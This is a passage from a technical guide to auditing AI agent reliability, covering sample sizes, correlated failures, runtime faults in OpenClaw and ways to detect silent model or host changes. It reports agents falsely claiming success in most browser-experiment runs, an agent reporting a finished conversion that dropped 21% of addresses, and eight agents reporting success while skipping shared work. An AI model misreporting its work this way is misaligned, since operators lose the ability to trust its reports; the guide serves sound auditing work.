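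Tests of more recent models show a similar pattern in other kinds of work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, using zero temperature wherever the model allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling problems, and from 26 airline customer-service tasks. (The airline benchmark originally had 50, but the other 24 contained errors.) For each task, the researchers took the share of successful runs, p, and calculated an outcome consistency score:

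consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time. It scores 0.36 if four of five runs agree, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, gives average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent with a typical score of 0.69 must have had mixed results on somewhere between a third and a half of the tasks.

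Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency improved little over two years of releases, even as accuracy rose. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model needs fewer repetitions. The study used one runtime for each benchmark, so the scores may not carry over to other runtimes.

A small number of runs can easily distort a measure, as happened in an early version of the study's paper. Its formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five looked as inconsistent as one that split three to two. The formula divided one estimate of variance by another, but only one of them included a correction for small samples, which made it 25% larger than the other with five runs. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the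 final version.

Repeating a task also can't expose a fault that occurs every time, because five failures out of five count as perfectly consistent behaviour. While checking the runtime they had used for GAIA, the Princeton researchers found that the agent failed every task involving an Excel file because a software component was missing.

Repeating the same requests helps only up to a point, because it gives no information about other requests. In Miller's example with 198 questions, a test comparing two models can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with 80% power if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Beyond that, more repetition would help only slightly, and adding new questions is more useful.

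Miller also recommends giving both versions the same requests and comparing the results request by request. This removes the noise from some requests being harder than others for both versions. In another of Miller's examples, it cuts the variance by a third. An operator can't do this with live conversations, because users ask each version for different things, but can replay saved requests on a copy of the system.

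The number of repetitions needed depends on the task. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates how many independent runs it takes to compare methods for improving agents automatically. The typical improvement reported in nine earlier papers was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes five runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, and 23 on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. For a gap of 1.2 points, the numbers rise to 33 and 181.

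### Promises that fail together

Wilson intervals and Fisher's test both assume that each promise succeeds or fails independently of the others, but promises from the same session often aren't independent. If the mail service is down during a session, the agent may break five promises to send email, but the operator has observed only one fault.

A standard formula estimates how many independent promises a sample is worth:

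effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of promises, m is the number in each session, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of promises from the same session. ρ is 0 when outcomes from one session are no more alike than outcomes from different sessions, and 1 when all the promises in a session succeed or fail together.

Suppose an audit covers 60 promises from 12 sessions, with five promises in each and a within-session correlation (ρ) of 0.3. The effective sample is 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 27. If the agent broke 12 of the 60 promises, the ordinary Wilson interval is 12% to 32%. With an effective sample of 27, it widens to about 9% to 38%.

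Related questions cause the same problem in published tests. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for groups of related questions, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, allowing for these groups tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the standard error by only 10%. An operator can't guess which of these tests an agent's sessions will resemble.

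A small audit has too few sessions to estimate ρ well. According to Bowyer and colleagues, even the usual correction for grouped data gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups. A simpler precaution is to count sessions with at least one failure, or to pick one promise at random from each session. Both methods lose some information, but they avoid treating several failures in the same session as independent.

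The browser-agent experiment had a similar limitation. In its largest comparison, the researcher used two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, and four tasks, with 20 runs for each pairing. Across these 160 runs, which took place without any deliberate interference, the agents never reported that they had failed:

| Task | False reports, Mistral Small | False reports, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
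| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Add a set number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete until one remains | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That makes 91 false reports and no honest admissions of failure. (In five more runs of the deletion task, Mistral Small reached the step limit without reporting anything.) If the 91 reports were independent, they would suggest that these agents admit failure less than about 3% of the time. But they came from only three tasks. When the researcher deliberately ended the login session halfway through the task, Mistral Small reported the failure honestly in 18 of 20 runs. More runs of the original four tasks would not have revealed this.

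### Choosing the data after seeing it

Operators usually audit an agent because something seems to have gone wrong. This makes the next audit likely to look better even if nobody fixes anything. Suppose an agent makes ten promises a week and its true failure rate stays at 20%. Its operator investigates whenever it breaks four or more in a week. By chance, that happens in about one week in eight, and the average failure rate in those weeks is 43%. In the following week, the expected rate is 20% again, so whatever the operator changed in between will probably seem to have worked, even if it had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

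The alarming week is a good reason to start an audit, but it shouldn't be part of the comparison. The operator can draw new samples from other weeks for each version.

Choosing the date of a suspected change after looking at the failures can also make an effect appear where there is none. For example, splitting the eight browser batches after the third, in the order the researcher listed them, gives seven false reports in 30 runs before the split and 27 in 59 after it. The rate appears to double from 23% to 46%, and an ordinary chi-squared test gives p ≈ 0.04, even though nothing had changed at that point. Of the seven possible splits, this one has the biggest apparent difference. An operator should take the date from the record of software releases, before seeing when the failures occurred.

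Testing many versions has a similar effect. If an operator makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, between versions that are equally reliable, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. With 20 comparisons, it is 64%. Trying several ways of counting failures on the same data also raises the risk, but by less, because the counts overlap. The usual protection is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, so an operator making ten would require p below 0.005. The stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect, so it's better to choose one main comparison in advance and use the others only to suggest further tests.

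### When the mix of tasks changes

An agent can become more reliable at every kind of task while its overall failure rate rises. Suppose users mostly asked for price lookups before an update, and afterwards, having heard that the new version handles long documents, mostly ask for reviews:

| Task | Broken before | Broken after |
|---|---|---|
| Price lookups | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Long reviews | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
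| All promises | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The new version does better on both lookups and reviews, but the overall failure rate nearly doubles because users ask it to do far more of the harder work. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A significance test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.02, which correctly detects that the overall rate has changed, but the test can't show that the change came from the users' requests rather than the new version.

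To remove the effect of the task mix, the operator can apply the new version's failure rates to the old version's tasks. With 80% lookups and 20% reviews, the new version would have broken 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% of its promises, compared with 18% for the old version. This is difficult in a small audit because there may be only a few promises for each kind of task. With 12 promises per version, the operator may only be able to list the tasks side by side and check whether they are comparable.

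Comparing tasks separately has its own risk, because a chance difference on one task can be mistaken for a real one. In the browser experiment, the researcher concluded that neither model was more reliable overall, because gpt-oss-120b did worse at adding elements and much better at deleting them. On the deletion task, gpt-oss-120b made two false reports and Mistral Small made 12, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002). On the adding task, the difference of 20 against 18 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.49), and so could Mistral Small's one extra false report on the changing controls. The results therefore show that gpt-oss-120b was better at deleting elements, but not that Mistral Small was better at any task.

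### Checking only what the agent delivered

A random sample can miss an entire kind of failure if the auditor draws it from the wrong list. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes an agent that tidied a folder of personal notes. It copied bookmarks from the notes into a spreadsheet and deleted 474 files. In its report, the agent explained what the files had contained and which ones it had kept.

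The owner confirmed that the number of deletions matched the report, that four files the agent said it had kept were still there, and that a sample of about eight of the spreadsheet's 723 rows matched the original notes. That night, a separately written program found another 196 web addresses in 90 of the notes. The agent had taken only the first address from each note, so the complete spreadsheet needed 919 rows. The owner could recover the missing addresses because a version-control system still held the deleted files.

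Checking more rows in the spreadsheet would not have revealed that 21% of the addresses were missing, because a missing address has no row to check. The owner could have verified all 723 rows and found every one correct without noticing the omission.

Even a small sample of the original notes would have worked much better. If the 90 affected notes were all among the 474 deleted files, a random sample of eight of those files would have included at least one affected note about 82% of the time. The owner would have had to look for every address in each note, because checking only the first would have repeated the agent's mistake.

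An audit of promises can go wrong in the same way if it starts from closed tickets, sent emails or messages announcing finished work, because a forgotten promise won't appear in any of them. An audit that starts from the transcripts avoids this.

Some omissions don't belong to any single job. The same owner had eight agents convert eight collections of code to a new format. All eight finished their own part and reported success, but none updated the shared document that tracked the whole project. An auditor who checked the eight jobs separately could have passed them all.

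### What one traced failure can prove

A small audit is much better at finding faults than at measuring how often they occur. One failure is enough to show that a fault exists if the auditor can follow it through the record step by step. For example, a single note with two web addresses but only one row in the spreadsheet would have proved that the conversion was losing data.

The login failures in the browser experiment are another example. Their rate was hard to estimate, but they happened in much the same way each time. In 81 undisturbed runs with three models, every successful run ended at the third step, when the agent clicked the login button. In every run that produced a false report, the agent took a fourth step and clicked the link that logged it out. Reading one of those runs closely would have taught an auditor more about what to fix than knowing only that the failure rate was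 38%.

Tracing a failure also suggests changes whose effects are large enough to detect in a small sample. The researcher added three harmless links at the top of the page, which moved the logout link from first place to fourth. The agent then made no false reports in 26 runs. If the true rate were still 38%, that would happen about four times in a million. The change did not teach the agent when to stop, and the failure could return with another page layout. The link's position also cannot be the whole cause, because Mistral Small did not click the same link in the same place. Nobody can investigate further on the same service, because the provider, Groq, has since withdrawn the Llama model.

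A small audit is more likely to find a common fault than a rare one. If a fault affects 20% of promises, and the promises are independent, an audit of 12 has a 93% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 5%, the chance is 46%, so finding no sign of it is only weak evidence that the agent is free of it.

Tracing a failure after an update shows that the new version has a fault, but not that the update introduced it. The operator can search the logs from before the update for the same sequence of steps. A single match would show that the fault is older than the update, although the update may still have made it more common.

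## What faults in the runtime stop an agent from following through?

Tracing a failure through the log is easier for an auditor who knows what the common faults look like there. Seven of them occur in the runtime:

| Fault | What the user sees | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime accepts a plan-only turn as finished | "I'm running it now", then silence | The run ends on a promise and contains no tool call |
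| It fails to recognise a tool call | Stray code in the chat, or nothing | A tool's name and arguments inside an ordinary message |
| The loop exits after a tool result | A blank reply, or none | A tool result followed by an empty response |
| The task drops out of the context | The agent stops midway, starts again or asks what to do | A summary or cut between the promise and the stall |
| A fallback swaps the model | A change in style or quality | A model name in the response that differs from the configured one |
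| Nothing schedules a deferred promise | Silence at the promised time | No scheduler entry, and no run at the due time |
| A finished result never reaches the user | Half a draft, or nothing | A complete reply in the transcript that is missing from the chat |

Most of the examples here come from OpenClaw, which connects a model to tools and to chat apps such as Discord and Telegram. Its developers publish detailed notes on what they fix, so its faults are easier to document than those of most runtimes, though not necessarily more common.

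### A plan accepted as a finished answer

OpenClaw's "strict-agentic" rule retries plan-only turns, in which the model states what it intends to do without using a tool or making progress. The runtime prompts the model again with an instruction to act now. If the model still doesn't act, the runtime stops and reports that the agent is blocked. The promise then counts as blocked and disclosed rather than broken.

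An operator may be wrong about whether the rule is on. OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026 calls it optional. According to comments in OpenClaw's code, it is on by default for OpenAI's GPT-5 family and does nothing for any other model, even if the operator switches it on. The comments also describe an earlier bug in which the code recognised "gpt-5.4" but not "openai/gpt-5.4", so operators who included the provider's name in their settings got the old behaviour and no error message.

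*Orchestrating with GPT 5.5* documents two gaps in the rule as of version 2026.4.14. The first concerns the user's message. OpenClaw retried only if the message looked like a request for action, which it judged by a list of verbs. The list included "check", "fix" and "run" but not "do", "send", "draft" or "create". A user who wrote "Draft a reply and send it to Maria" could therefore get a plan and no retry. (The guide's own example is "do another pass then send this for a deeper review". It contains "review", which is on the list, so either the example is wrong or the code did more than look for the word.)

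The second gap is the short list of phrases that the rule looked for in the agent's reply. The rule triggered a retry only when both lists matched, so a plan-only reply such as "Great. I'm running it now." got through even when the user had just typed "GO".

The guide's own set-up combines patches to both lists with the narration guard, which warns the user but doesn't retry. The guide also suggests reversing the first list, so that OpenClaw retries after every message except small talk such as "thanks" or "lol". This would handle verbs nobody thought to list, but it would also push the agent to act when the user had only asked a question, or when the agent was right to wait for approval before deleting something. The guide gives no failure rates for any of these set-ups.

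### OpenClaw's test of GPT-5.5 against Claude Opus 4.6

The strict-agentic rule was part of a wider effort to make GPT-5.5 work as well in OpenClaw as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The developers acknowledged that comparisons between the two had rested on anecdotes, so they wrote a test that puts both models through the same five scenarios:

| Scenario | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| The user briefly approves a plan | The agent restates the plan and calls no tool |
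| The model or runtime changes partway through a task | The agent loses track of the task or stops |
| The agent reads code and documentation and reports on them | A thin summary, or an early stop |
| The task depends on an attached image | The agent ignores the image or describes it vaguely |
| The agent changes real data while the runtime shortens its context | The record doesn't make clear that repeating the change is unsafe |

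The test compares GPT-5.5 with Opus on the completion rate, the rate of unintended stops, the share of valid tool calls, and the number of fake successes. GPT-5.5 passes if it covers the same scenarios as Opus, does no worse on the first three measures, and has no fake successes. If the test equipment breaks down, the developers are supposed to wait for a clean run before reaching a verdict.

They also required a separate set of tests to pass before claiming that GPT-5.5 had caught up. These tests check whether OpenClaw gives the model the true reason for a failure, such as an expired login or a network fault. Earlier versions could give a vague or wrong reason, and the model would then try the wrong fix or keep requesting a permission that the runtime couldn't grant.

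Five scenarios provide little evidence of reliability. If each runs once, an agent that completes all five could still have a true failure rate of about 45%. The pass rule also makes no allowance for chance. If both models have a true completion rate of 80% on such tasks, GPT-5.5 would still complete fewer of the five than Opus, and so fail, in about a third of tests. Only the first scenario is directly about keeping a promise, and none involves work due after the run ends.

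A pass would not show that the two models are equally reliable, either. The strict-agentic rule works only for GPT-5 models, so the test compares GPT-5.5 with retries against Opus without them. That is a fair comparison for an operator choosing between the two in OpenClaw, but it is weak evidence of how they would compare in another runtime.

The documentation describes the test without giving results. Another copy of the page names Claude Opus 4.7 as the model to match but is otherwise almost unchanged, so it is even harder to know what anyone ran. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *Docs map* no longer listed the page. The December version of OpenClaw's *Configuration — agents* doesn't include the strict-agentic rule in its settings. The developers may have removed the rule, renamed it or built it in permanently. An operator on a current version can find out by searching the logs for plan-only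 turns and checking what the runtime did next.

### A tool call treated as text

A model writes a tool call as a string of tokens in a set format, and a parser turns the string into a structured request. The parser is usually part of the serving stack, although some runtimes parse the calls themselves for models that run locally. If the parser doesn't recognise the format, the call stays in the message as text, which may have happened in the forum thread about GPT-5.2. The runtime then finds no tool call and ends the run.

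A parser can also throw away a call it can't read. The log then looks as if the model never tried, and only the raw output shows that it did. A more lenient parser recovers some of these calls, but if it is too lenient, the runtime may execute a command the model was only quoting as an example.

A similar failure can happen before the model writes anything. The runtime sends the provider a definition of each tool, and the provider may reject a definition that breaks its formatting rules. In OpenClaw, this could happen to tools that take no arguments, and to plugin tools that take a list without specifying what the list contains. OpenClaw fixed the second problem in a May 2026 beta. The trace is a provider error about the definition, which appears before the agent promises anything.

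Local models carry an extra risk because a model that chats fluently may still be unable to use tools. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, local model setup now checks tool use separately from an ordinary reply and keeps the previous default model if the new one can't be activated.

### A run that stops after a tool result

After a tool returns its result, the model should take the next step or write its report. Sometimes it produces an empty response instead, or only reasoning that the user can't see. Neither contains a tool call, so a simple agent loop treats either one as the final answer.

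The user gets a blank message whether the work is finished or not. If the last tool call completed the job, only the report is missing, but if more steps remained, the agent has broken its promise. The log ends the same way in both cases, so the auditor needs to check the state of the task itself to see whether the work was done.

OpenClaw's *2026.6.9 beta.1*, released in June 2026, retries both kinds of turn. A retry might repeat an action the tool had already completed, such as sending an email. When a provider temporarily refuses requests because there are too many, OpenClaw reduces this risk by continuing from the existing transcript. It instructs the model to preserve completed work and to inspect any interrupted action before repeating it. If the turn recovers, the saved conversation contains no error message, so an auditor who reads only the conversation may not know that anything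 went wrong.

A run can also stop after a tool has failed. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the project's own notes, lists a fix for this in version 2026.11.3, released on 10 November. Before the fix, OpenClaw could silently end a turn as a success although a tool had failed and the agent had not responded to the failure. An operator who installs this version may see more reported failures even if the agent completes as much work as before, so a count of error messages would make the new version look worse. In a ledger of promises, some verdicts should move from "broken" to "blocked and disclosed".

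### A task lost from the context

The runtime fits a long session into the model's context window by removing old messages or replacing them with a summary, which developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out an unfinished task, the next prompt contains no sign that the agent promised anything. The agent may then stop, start the job again, ask the user what to do, or even deny having made the promise.

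After compaction, the transcript still contains the promise, so an auditor can mistake the failure for the model's fault. The auditor needs to see the prompt that the runtime built after compaction. Since version 2026.4.25, OpenClaw has collected operating data on how it assembles the context, but an auditor also needs the text of the summary to check whether it kept the task. Runtimes can lose information in other ways too. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost part of the model's reasoning history.

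OpenClaw's developers acknowledged in their account of the GPT-5.5 work that a long task could lose its state during compaction and seem to the user to have silently disappeared. They responded by showing such tasks as paused, blocked or abandoned. This lets the user restart the work, but compaction can still drop it from the summary. A runtime could go further by keeping unfinished promises in a separate list and adding the list to the prompt after every compaction.

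The same problem can affect an agent's standing instructions. OpenClaw's settings limit how many characters of its startup files and skill descriptions go into the prompt. An operator who adds a rule such as "always confirm that the email was sent" to the end of a long file should check that the model receives it.

### A silent change of model

Many operators give the runtime a list of fallback models to try if the first one fails. The user then gets an answer instead of an error, but the answer comes from a model the operator may not have tested. *Orchestrating with GPT 5.5* describes a channel that was stuck on GPT-5.3 Codex for days after one server error. It also says that OpenClaw's reset command doesn't reliably undo the switch, so the operator has to select the intended model by name.

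The error messages can be confusing too. According to the guide, when GPT-5.3 Codex hits its usage limit, jobs that OpenClaw has handed to a subagent fail with a "FailoverError", with no mention of the limit. Meanwhile, the usage display may show 0%.

Fixing one fault can make another more common. OpenClaw used to leave a turn stuck if the model's output stopped arriving. Since the May 2026 beta, it tries another account and then the fallback models. Users wait less, but more of their requests may go to a weaker model. Switching models can also turn off protections without notice. For example, if GPT-5.5 fails and the fallback is a Gemini model, the strict-agentic rule no longer applies, because it covers only the GPT-5 family.

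### A promise that nothing schedules

If an agent promises to send something tonight, the auditor can look for a scheduler entry created at the time of the promise. If there is no entry, the agent never arranged the work. If an entry exists but no run followed, the fault is probably in the scheduler. OpenClaw version 2026.11.3 fixed a scheduler fault in which a storage failure in the queue of scheduled jobs could shut down the Gateway, the central process that handles OpenClaw's sessions and channels.

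OpenClaw's "inferred commitments" feature, which stored follow-ups, would have helped less than its name implies. It was off by default and delivered follow-ups through "heartbeat", a run that starts at regular intervals. By default, an agent could deliver at most three follow-ups a day in each session. More importantly, these runs had no access to OpenClaw's tools, so an agent that had promised to send the sales figures could ask its user about them that evening but couldn't fetch or send them.

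OpenClaw removed the feature in version 2026.8.1 and now requires an explicit automation for any reminder or scheduled work. The upgrade also deletes follow-ups stored by earlier versions, so the transcript could still show a promise that was made before the upgrade and due after it, even though the runtime no longer has any record of it.

### A result that never arrives

The agent can do the work and write a good reply that the user never receives. Some chat channels show a live preview while the model is still writing, and the runtime is supposed to replace it with the finished answer. A fault that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.16-beta.7 could leave the user with only the preview. The transcript doesn't show this fault, so the auditor has to open the chat or check the runtime's delivery records.

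When an agent's message gets lost, whether the agent kept its promise depends on what it promised. If it promised to move a call and the calendar shows the new time, it kept the promise even though the confirmation never reached the user. But if it promised to tell the user the price of TSLA, it didn't keep the promise, because the user never received the price.

Delivery records can also show a failure when the message arrived. OpenClaw fixed a bug that displayed a failure warning after some Discord replies had been delivered. An auditor who counted these warnings would have overcounted failures, and a user who believed one might have asked the agent to repeat work it had already done.

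### An agent that is silent but working

An agent that has been silent for a long time may still be working. According to *Orchestrating with GPT 5.5*, the model can work for 10 to 30 minutes or more without posting a message, for example while it runs a chain of commands on remote machines. Discord's typing indicator disappears after about two minutes, so a busy agent looks as if it has stopped. The agent may also be waiting because a provider has limited its rate of requests.

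The guide recommends three checks before restarting anything:

- See when the runtime last wrote to the session's transcript file. A change within the past minute means that the agent is alive.
- Look at the Gateway's log for the past five minutes.
- Read the latest tool calls and results to see what the agent is doing.

It treats the agent as stuck if the file hasn't changed for more than two minutes and the other records show no new activity. But a single command, such as a large software build, can run for much longer than that, and the transcript may not change until the command returns a result. I would also check whether the command's process is still running.

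Restarting an agent too early can cause the failure the operator was worried about. According to the guide, a restart in the middle of a series of tool calls can corrupt the agent's state and lose the work. An auditor shouldn't count silence alone as a broken promise, and should wait if the run is still going and the work isn't due yet.

### The same weights at different hosts

All of these faults can occur even when the model's output reaches the runtime intact. The serving stack can cause similar failures before that point. This is easiest to see with open-weight models, because outsiders can compare the many companies that host the same weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI said in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check.

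Its answer, described in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, was to send 4,000 requests to each host and compare the responses with those from its own servers. The verifier measures two things. "Trigger similarity" is the extent to which a host returns tool calls for the same requests as Moonshot does. "Schema accuracy" is the share of the host's tool calls whose arguments have the required form. These are some of the results for one version of the model, K2-0905, on 15 November 2025:

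| Host or serving software | Trigger similarity | Tool calls returned | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | (reference) | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

Trigger similarity is an F1 score, which here works out as:

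similarity = 2 × matching calls / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

For Nebius, this implies about 485 matching calls (0.506 × 1,918 / 2). Moonshot's servers returned a tool call for 1,274 requests, so Nebius returned none for about 790 of those, or 62%. Some difference is normal, since Moonshot's own servers averaged 84% when it repeated the test on them, and the company accepts anything above 80%. Nebius was far below that. To an operator, many of the missing calls could look like plan-only turns caused by the model itself.

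The test of another model, K2 Thinking, showed the opposite problem. A host called Chutes returned tool calls for 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's servers returned them for 1,958. Every call that Groq returned was valid, but it often called tools on different requests from Moonshot, which is why the verifier needs both measures.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells access to its own servers. It also treats its own output as correct, so the similarity score measures agreement with Moonshot, not quality. Half of the test requests are public, and a host could tune its software to them. The figures are more than a year old and hosts have had time to fix their faults, so they don't show which host is best today, but they are good evidence that the choice of host can matter a great deal. Anyone can repeat the test, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*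 offers a separate implementation.

#### How vLLM lost most of its tool calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how such differences arise. vLLM is open-source software for running models on a server. When an engineer first ran K2-0905 on it with Moonshot's test, it produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's servers. Most of the missing calls had become ordinary text responses. The engineer found three causes:

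- The prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those formatting options that the model's files explicitly declared, and the files didn't declare this one. The model therefore continued the conversation as plain text and didn't respond as an assistant.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the code for the list appeared in the prompt.
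- The parser expected each call to have an ID like "functions.search:2". If the model wrote "search:2", the parser failed and discarded the whole call, even though the rest of it was valid.

The engineer found the first cause by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level interface that didn't reformat it. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that vLLM's formatting had caused them, rather than the model's weights.

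The third cause especially affects agents that switch models. When the conversation history contained IDs from another system, K2 tended to imitate them and write malformed IDs. Moonshot's servers rename old IDs before they reach the model, but vLLM didn't. An agent that falls back from another model to K2 mid-session could therefore produce broken calls that never appear in tests that start with an empty history.

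After the fixes, vLLM's results table shows 1,007 valid calls (the text gives 971). Trigger similarity was about 84%, the same as between repeated runs on Moonshot's own servers. But 318 calls were still invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's servers prevent this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks tokens that would name an unavailable tool. Moonshot's perfect score for schema accuracy is therefore partly due to its serving software.

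#### Checking a host

Moonshot has since released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about low scores came from incorrect settings for picking tokens. Moonshot now enforces the correct settings on its own servers when the model is reasoning, and checks that the runtime passes the earlier reasoning back. The verifier's six parts cover settings, tool calls, two kinds of image task, long mathematical answers and coding. The long answers are meant to expose memory faults and the effects of compressing the weights, which short tests can miss.

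The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few operators will run it. The older tool-call test needs much less computing. An operator who reaches a model through OpenRouter can use the older test to check one host at a time, then restrict the agent's requests to a host that passes. Without that restriction, two turns in the same session may come from different serving stacks, even though the operator has changed nothing.

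## How do you tell a runtime regression from a change in the model?

A runtime regression is a rise in failures caused by a change in the runtime while the model stays the same. Operators rarely see one in isolation because several things tend to change at once. Suppose an operator installs a new runtime that also switches the default model from A to B and rewrites the standing instructions. In the same week, another department starts giving the agent longer jobs. The failure rate rises from 10% to 41.25%.

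The runtime, the model, the prompts and the tasks all changed. Each can be old or new, which makes 16 combinations, and the operator has seen only two of them. The figures fit equally well whether the whole rise came from the runtime, the model, the prompts, the tasks or an interaction between any of these. Collecting another 10,000 promises under the same two combinations would measure both rates more precisely, but it wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

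Statisticians call this confounding, and it affects public leaderboards too. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one runtime. Over all the runs, runtimes seemed to account for 38% of the variation in the agents' ability. In the 35 runs where every model had at least two runtimes and every runtime at least two models, the share was 14%. For most of the other runs, the statistical model had to divide the credit largely by assumption. (The 14% is imprecise too, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.)

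To tell a runtime regression from a change in the model, an operator has to observe more combinations of runtime and model. This is easiest with existing records, but the strongest methods require running the agent again.

### Confirm what actually ran

Nous Research's *Troubleshooting* contains a checklist called "My Agent Feels Dumber" for users of Hermes Agent. It puts the most frequent causes first, though it gives no counts:

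| Step | What to check | How it can look like a worse model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model in use | The user switched to a faster model for a simple task and forgot to switch back |
| 2 | How full the context window is | Replies get cut off, or the agent loses track of earlier details |
| 3 | The context length that Hermes detected | Hermes compresses the conversation far too early |
| 4 | When the agent saved a memory | The agent doesn't know something it said it had saved |
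| 5 | What the memory can hold | The agent can't recall a long discussion from last week |
| 6 | Which skills and tools are loaded | The agent handles a familiar job naively |
| 7 | Whether compression has run | The agent remembers the outline but not the details |

Only the first step concerns the model, and the cause there is usually a setting. Changing the main model on the Hermes dashboard affects only new sessions, so an open chat can keep running the old model until it ends. An auditor who sorts promises by the date of the switch would assign some to the wrong model.

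The fourth step covers a case where the agent keeps its promise but appears to have broken it. When a user asks Hermes to remember something, it writes the memory to disk at once, but the runtime loads saved memories into the prompt only when a session starts. If compression later removes the original message, the agent may not know the fact, even though it told the truth about saving it.

The checklist covers the current session. To compare two periods, an operator needs the same information about both and has to get it from the log.

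### Line up failures with release dates

The next step is to plot the failures by the day each run took place, not the day someone complained about it, and mark every change to the runtime, model, prompts and provider. If failures rose on 12 May and the operator switched models on 20 May, the switch did not cause the rise. Dates can rule out a cause more reliably than they can confirm one, because something else may have changed on the same day.

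An upgrade is more informative when it reaches users at different times. Suppose the new runtime reached an agent's Discord channel on Monday and its Telegram channel on Thursday, and failures rose in each channel on the day it was upgraded. A change in the provider's servers would probably have affected both channels at once, so the runtime is the more likely cause.

This method works only for changes that have known dates. A provider can change a hosted model without announcing it or giving it a new name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then rolled back the update within four days, keeping the name GPT-4o throughout.

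### Does the API still serve the same model?

Responses from OpenAI's older interface came with a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that had handled the request, which gave operators some help in telling a runtime regression from a change in the model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names. Even dated names, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version, returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. No code accounted for more than 19% of the responses from any model.

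An operator who treated each new code as a model change would therefore get constant false alarms. A new code doesn't show that the weights changed or that the model behaved differently. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

Testing the model's output is more useful. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. The values fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and average the values for each token. They then compare two periods:

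S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the method uses the idea behind Fisher's test. It shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and counts how often S comes out at least as large as the observed value. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

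Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (a model at a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints for that version. The two studies covered different periods, but the contrast suggests that a provider can alter its configuration often without changing the model's output much.

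An alarm from this test means that something changed, but the operator can't tell from it whether the change was in the model or the provider's software. The test also covers only the first token of a reply. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten replies by making the model more likely to stop sooner, which might leave the first token unchanged. Missing that change would be especially serious for an operator investigating plan-only turns. The researchers also found that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities.

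*API-TAIL* (2026) introduces a test for whether a host has replaced the promised model with another. The test looks for responses that the genuine model would be unlikely to produce, which allows for harmless differences between honest hosts. It stayed within its false-alarm limit at all 26 honest endpoints and detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. The auditor has to score the responses on their own hardware, so the method suits open-weight models best.

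Tests that look for a change need a sample from before it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), for example, describes a method with an initial stage and a later detection stage. An operator who starts monitoring after failures have risen sharply has no earlier sample to compare with.

### Roll back one component

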